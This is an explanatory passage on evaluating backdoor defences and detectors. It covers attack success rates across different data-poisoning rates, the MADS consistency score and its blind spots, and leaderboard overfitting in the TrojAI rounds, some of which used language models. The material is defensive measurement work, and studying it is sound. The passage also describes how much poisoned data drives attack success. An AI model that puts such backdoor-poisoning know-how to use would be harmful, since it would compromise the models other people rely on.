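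Averaging over other settings can also hide large differences. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, the ASR after Metasift averaged 36.7% over four poisoning rates, but the ASR was 8.3% when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned and 68.3% when 20% was. An owner who expects an attacker to control only a little of the data can therefore expect a much lower ASR than the average.

### Consistency across datasets

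Abad and colleagues also propose a score for how much a defence's ASR changes from one dataset to another, the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each combination of other settings, such as the attack and the model design, they average the defence's ASR over the datasets. They then take the distance between each dataset's ASR and that average:

MADS = average over all settings and datasets of |ASR on the dataset − average ASR over the datasets|

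If a defence leaves an ASR of 10% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 40% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet-1K, the average is 40%. The three results are 30, 0 and 30 points from that average, so the MADS is 20. A lower MADS means the results are more consistent, but not necessarily better, since a defence that left an ASR of 95% on every dataset would get a perfect score of 0.

Only three defences had a MADS near zero, and all three had serious problems on ImageNet-1K. Two of them, I-BAU and Trap and Replace, reduced clean accuracy there to almost nothing, so their consistent ASRs don't show that they are good defences. The third, PDB, failed completely on that dataset. Abad and colleagues point out these failures, but a reader who saw only the MADS ranking would pick the wrong defences. Papers that report MADS should also report the average ASR and the clean accuracy on each dataset.

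MADS also does not account for variation between model designs. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% with DenseNet-121 and about 51% with ViT-B/16, a design from a different family.

### Repeated submissions to a leaderboard

A team that submits many versions of a detector can get a high score by luck. Suppose a team submits 20 versions, each with a true AUROC of 0.90, to a test set of 50 clean and 50 backdoored models. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.96 on average. Real versions of one detector tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the team could also use each result to decide what to change.

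TrojAI's organisers kept holdout sets to check for this. Two teams passed the first round but missed its pass mark on the holdout set, where their cross-entropy was at least 0.05 and 0.07 worse. However, the holdout set had only 100 models, and a few confident mistakes can change cross-entropy by that much.

Reese and colleagues later made a more careful comparison for round 4, which had 288 test models and 288 holdout models. They ran the submitted detectors on the training, test and holdout sets and plotted several teams' results over time. If repeated submissions had inflated the scores, the detectors would have done better on the test set than on the holdout set. They found no significant advantage on the test set.

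Detectors often performed better on the public training models than on either hidden set. Three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but well enough on the test set to pass the round. Scores on the training models would therefore have been a poor guide to how these detectors performed on new models.

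The comparison covers one round and could have missed a small effect. With 144 models of each kind, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of 0.019, so an inflation of 0.02 or 0.03 would be hard to distinguish from chance. The risk of inflation is greater with small test sets, and TrojAI's language-model rounds, one of which had only 12 test models, had no holdout set.

A holdout set from the same round also can't show whether a detector works on other kinds of models. Reese and colleagues tested this by taking detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4, which all used image classifiers, and running them on models from the other two rounds. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 models but poorly on models from rounds 2 and 4. Another team's detectors worked on more models from other rounds as the program went on. Some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 models and reasonably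 well on round 3 models.
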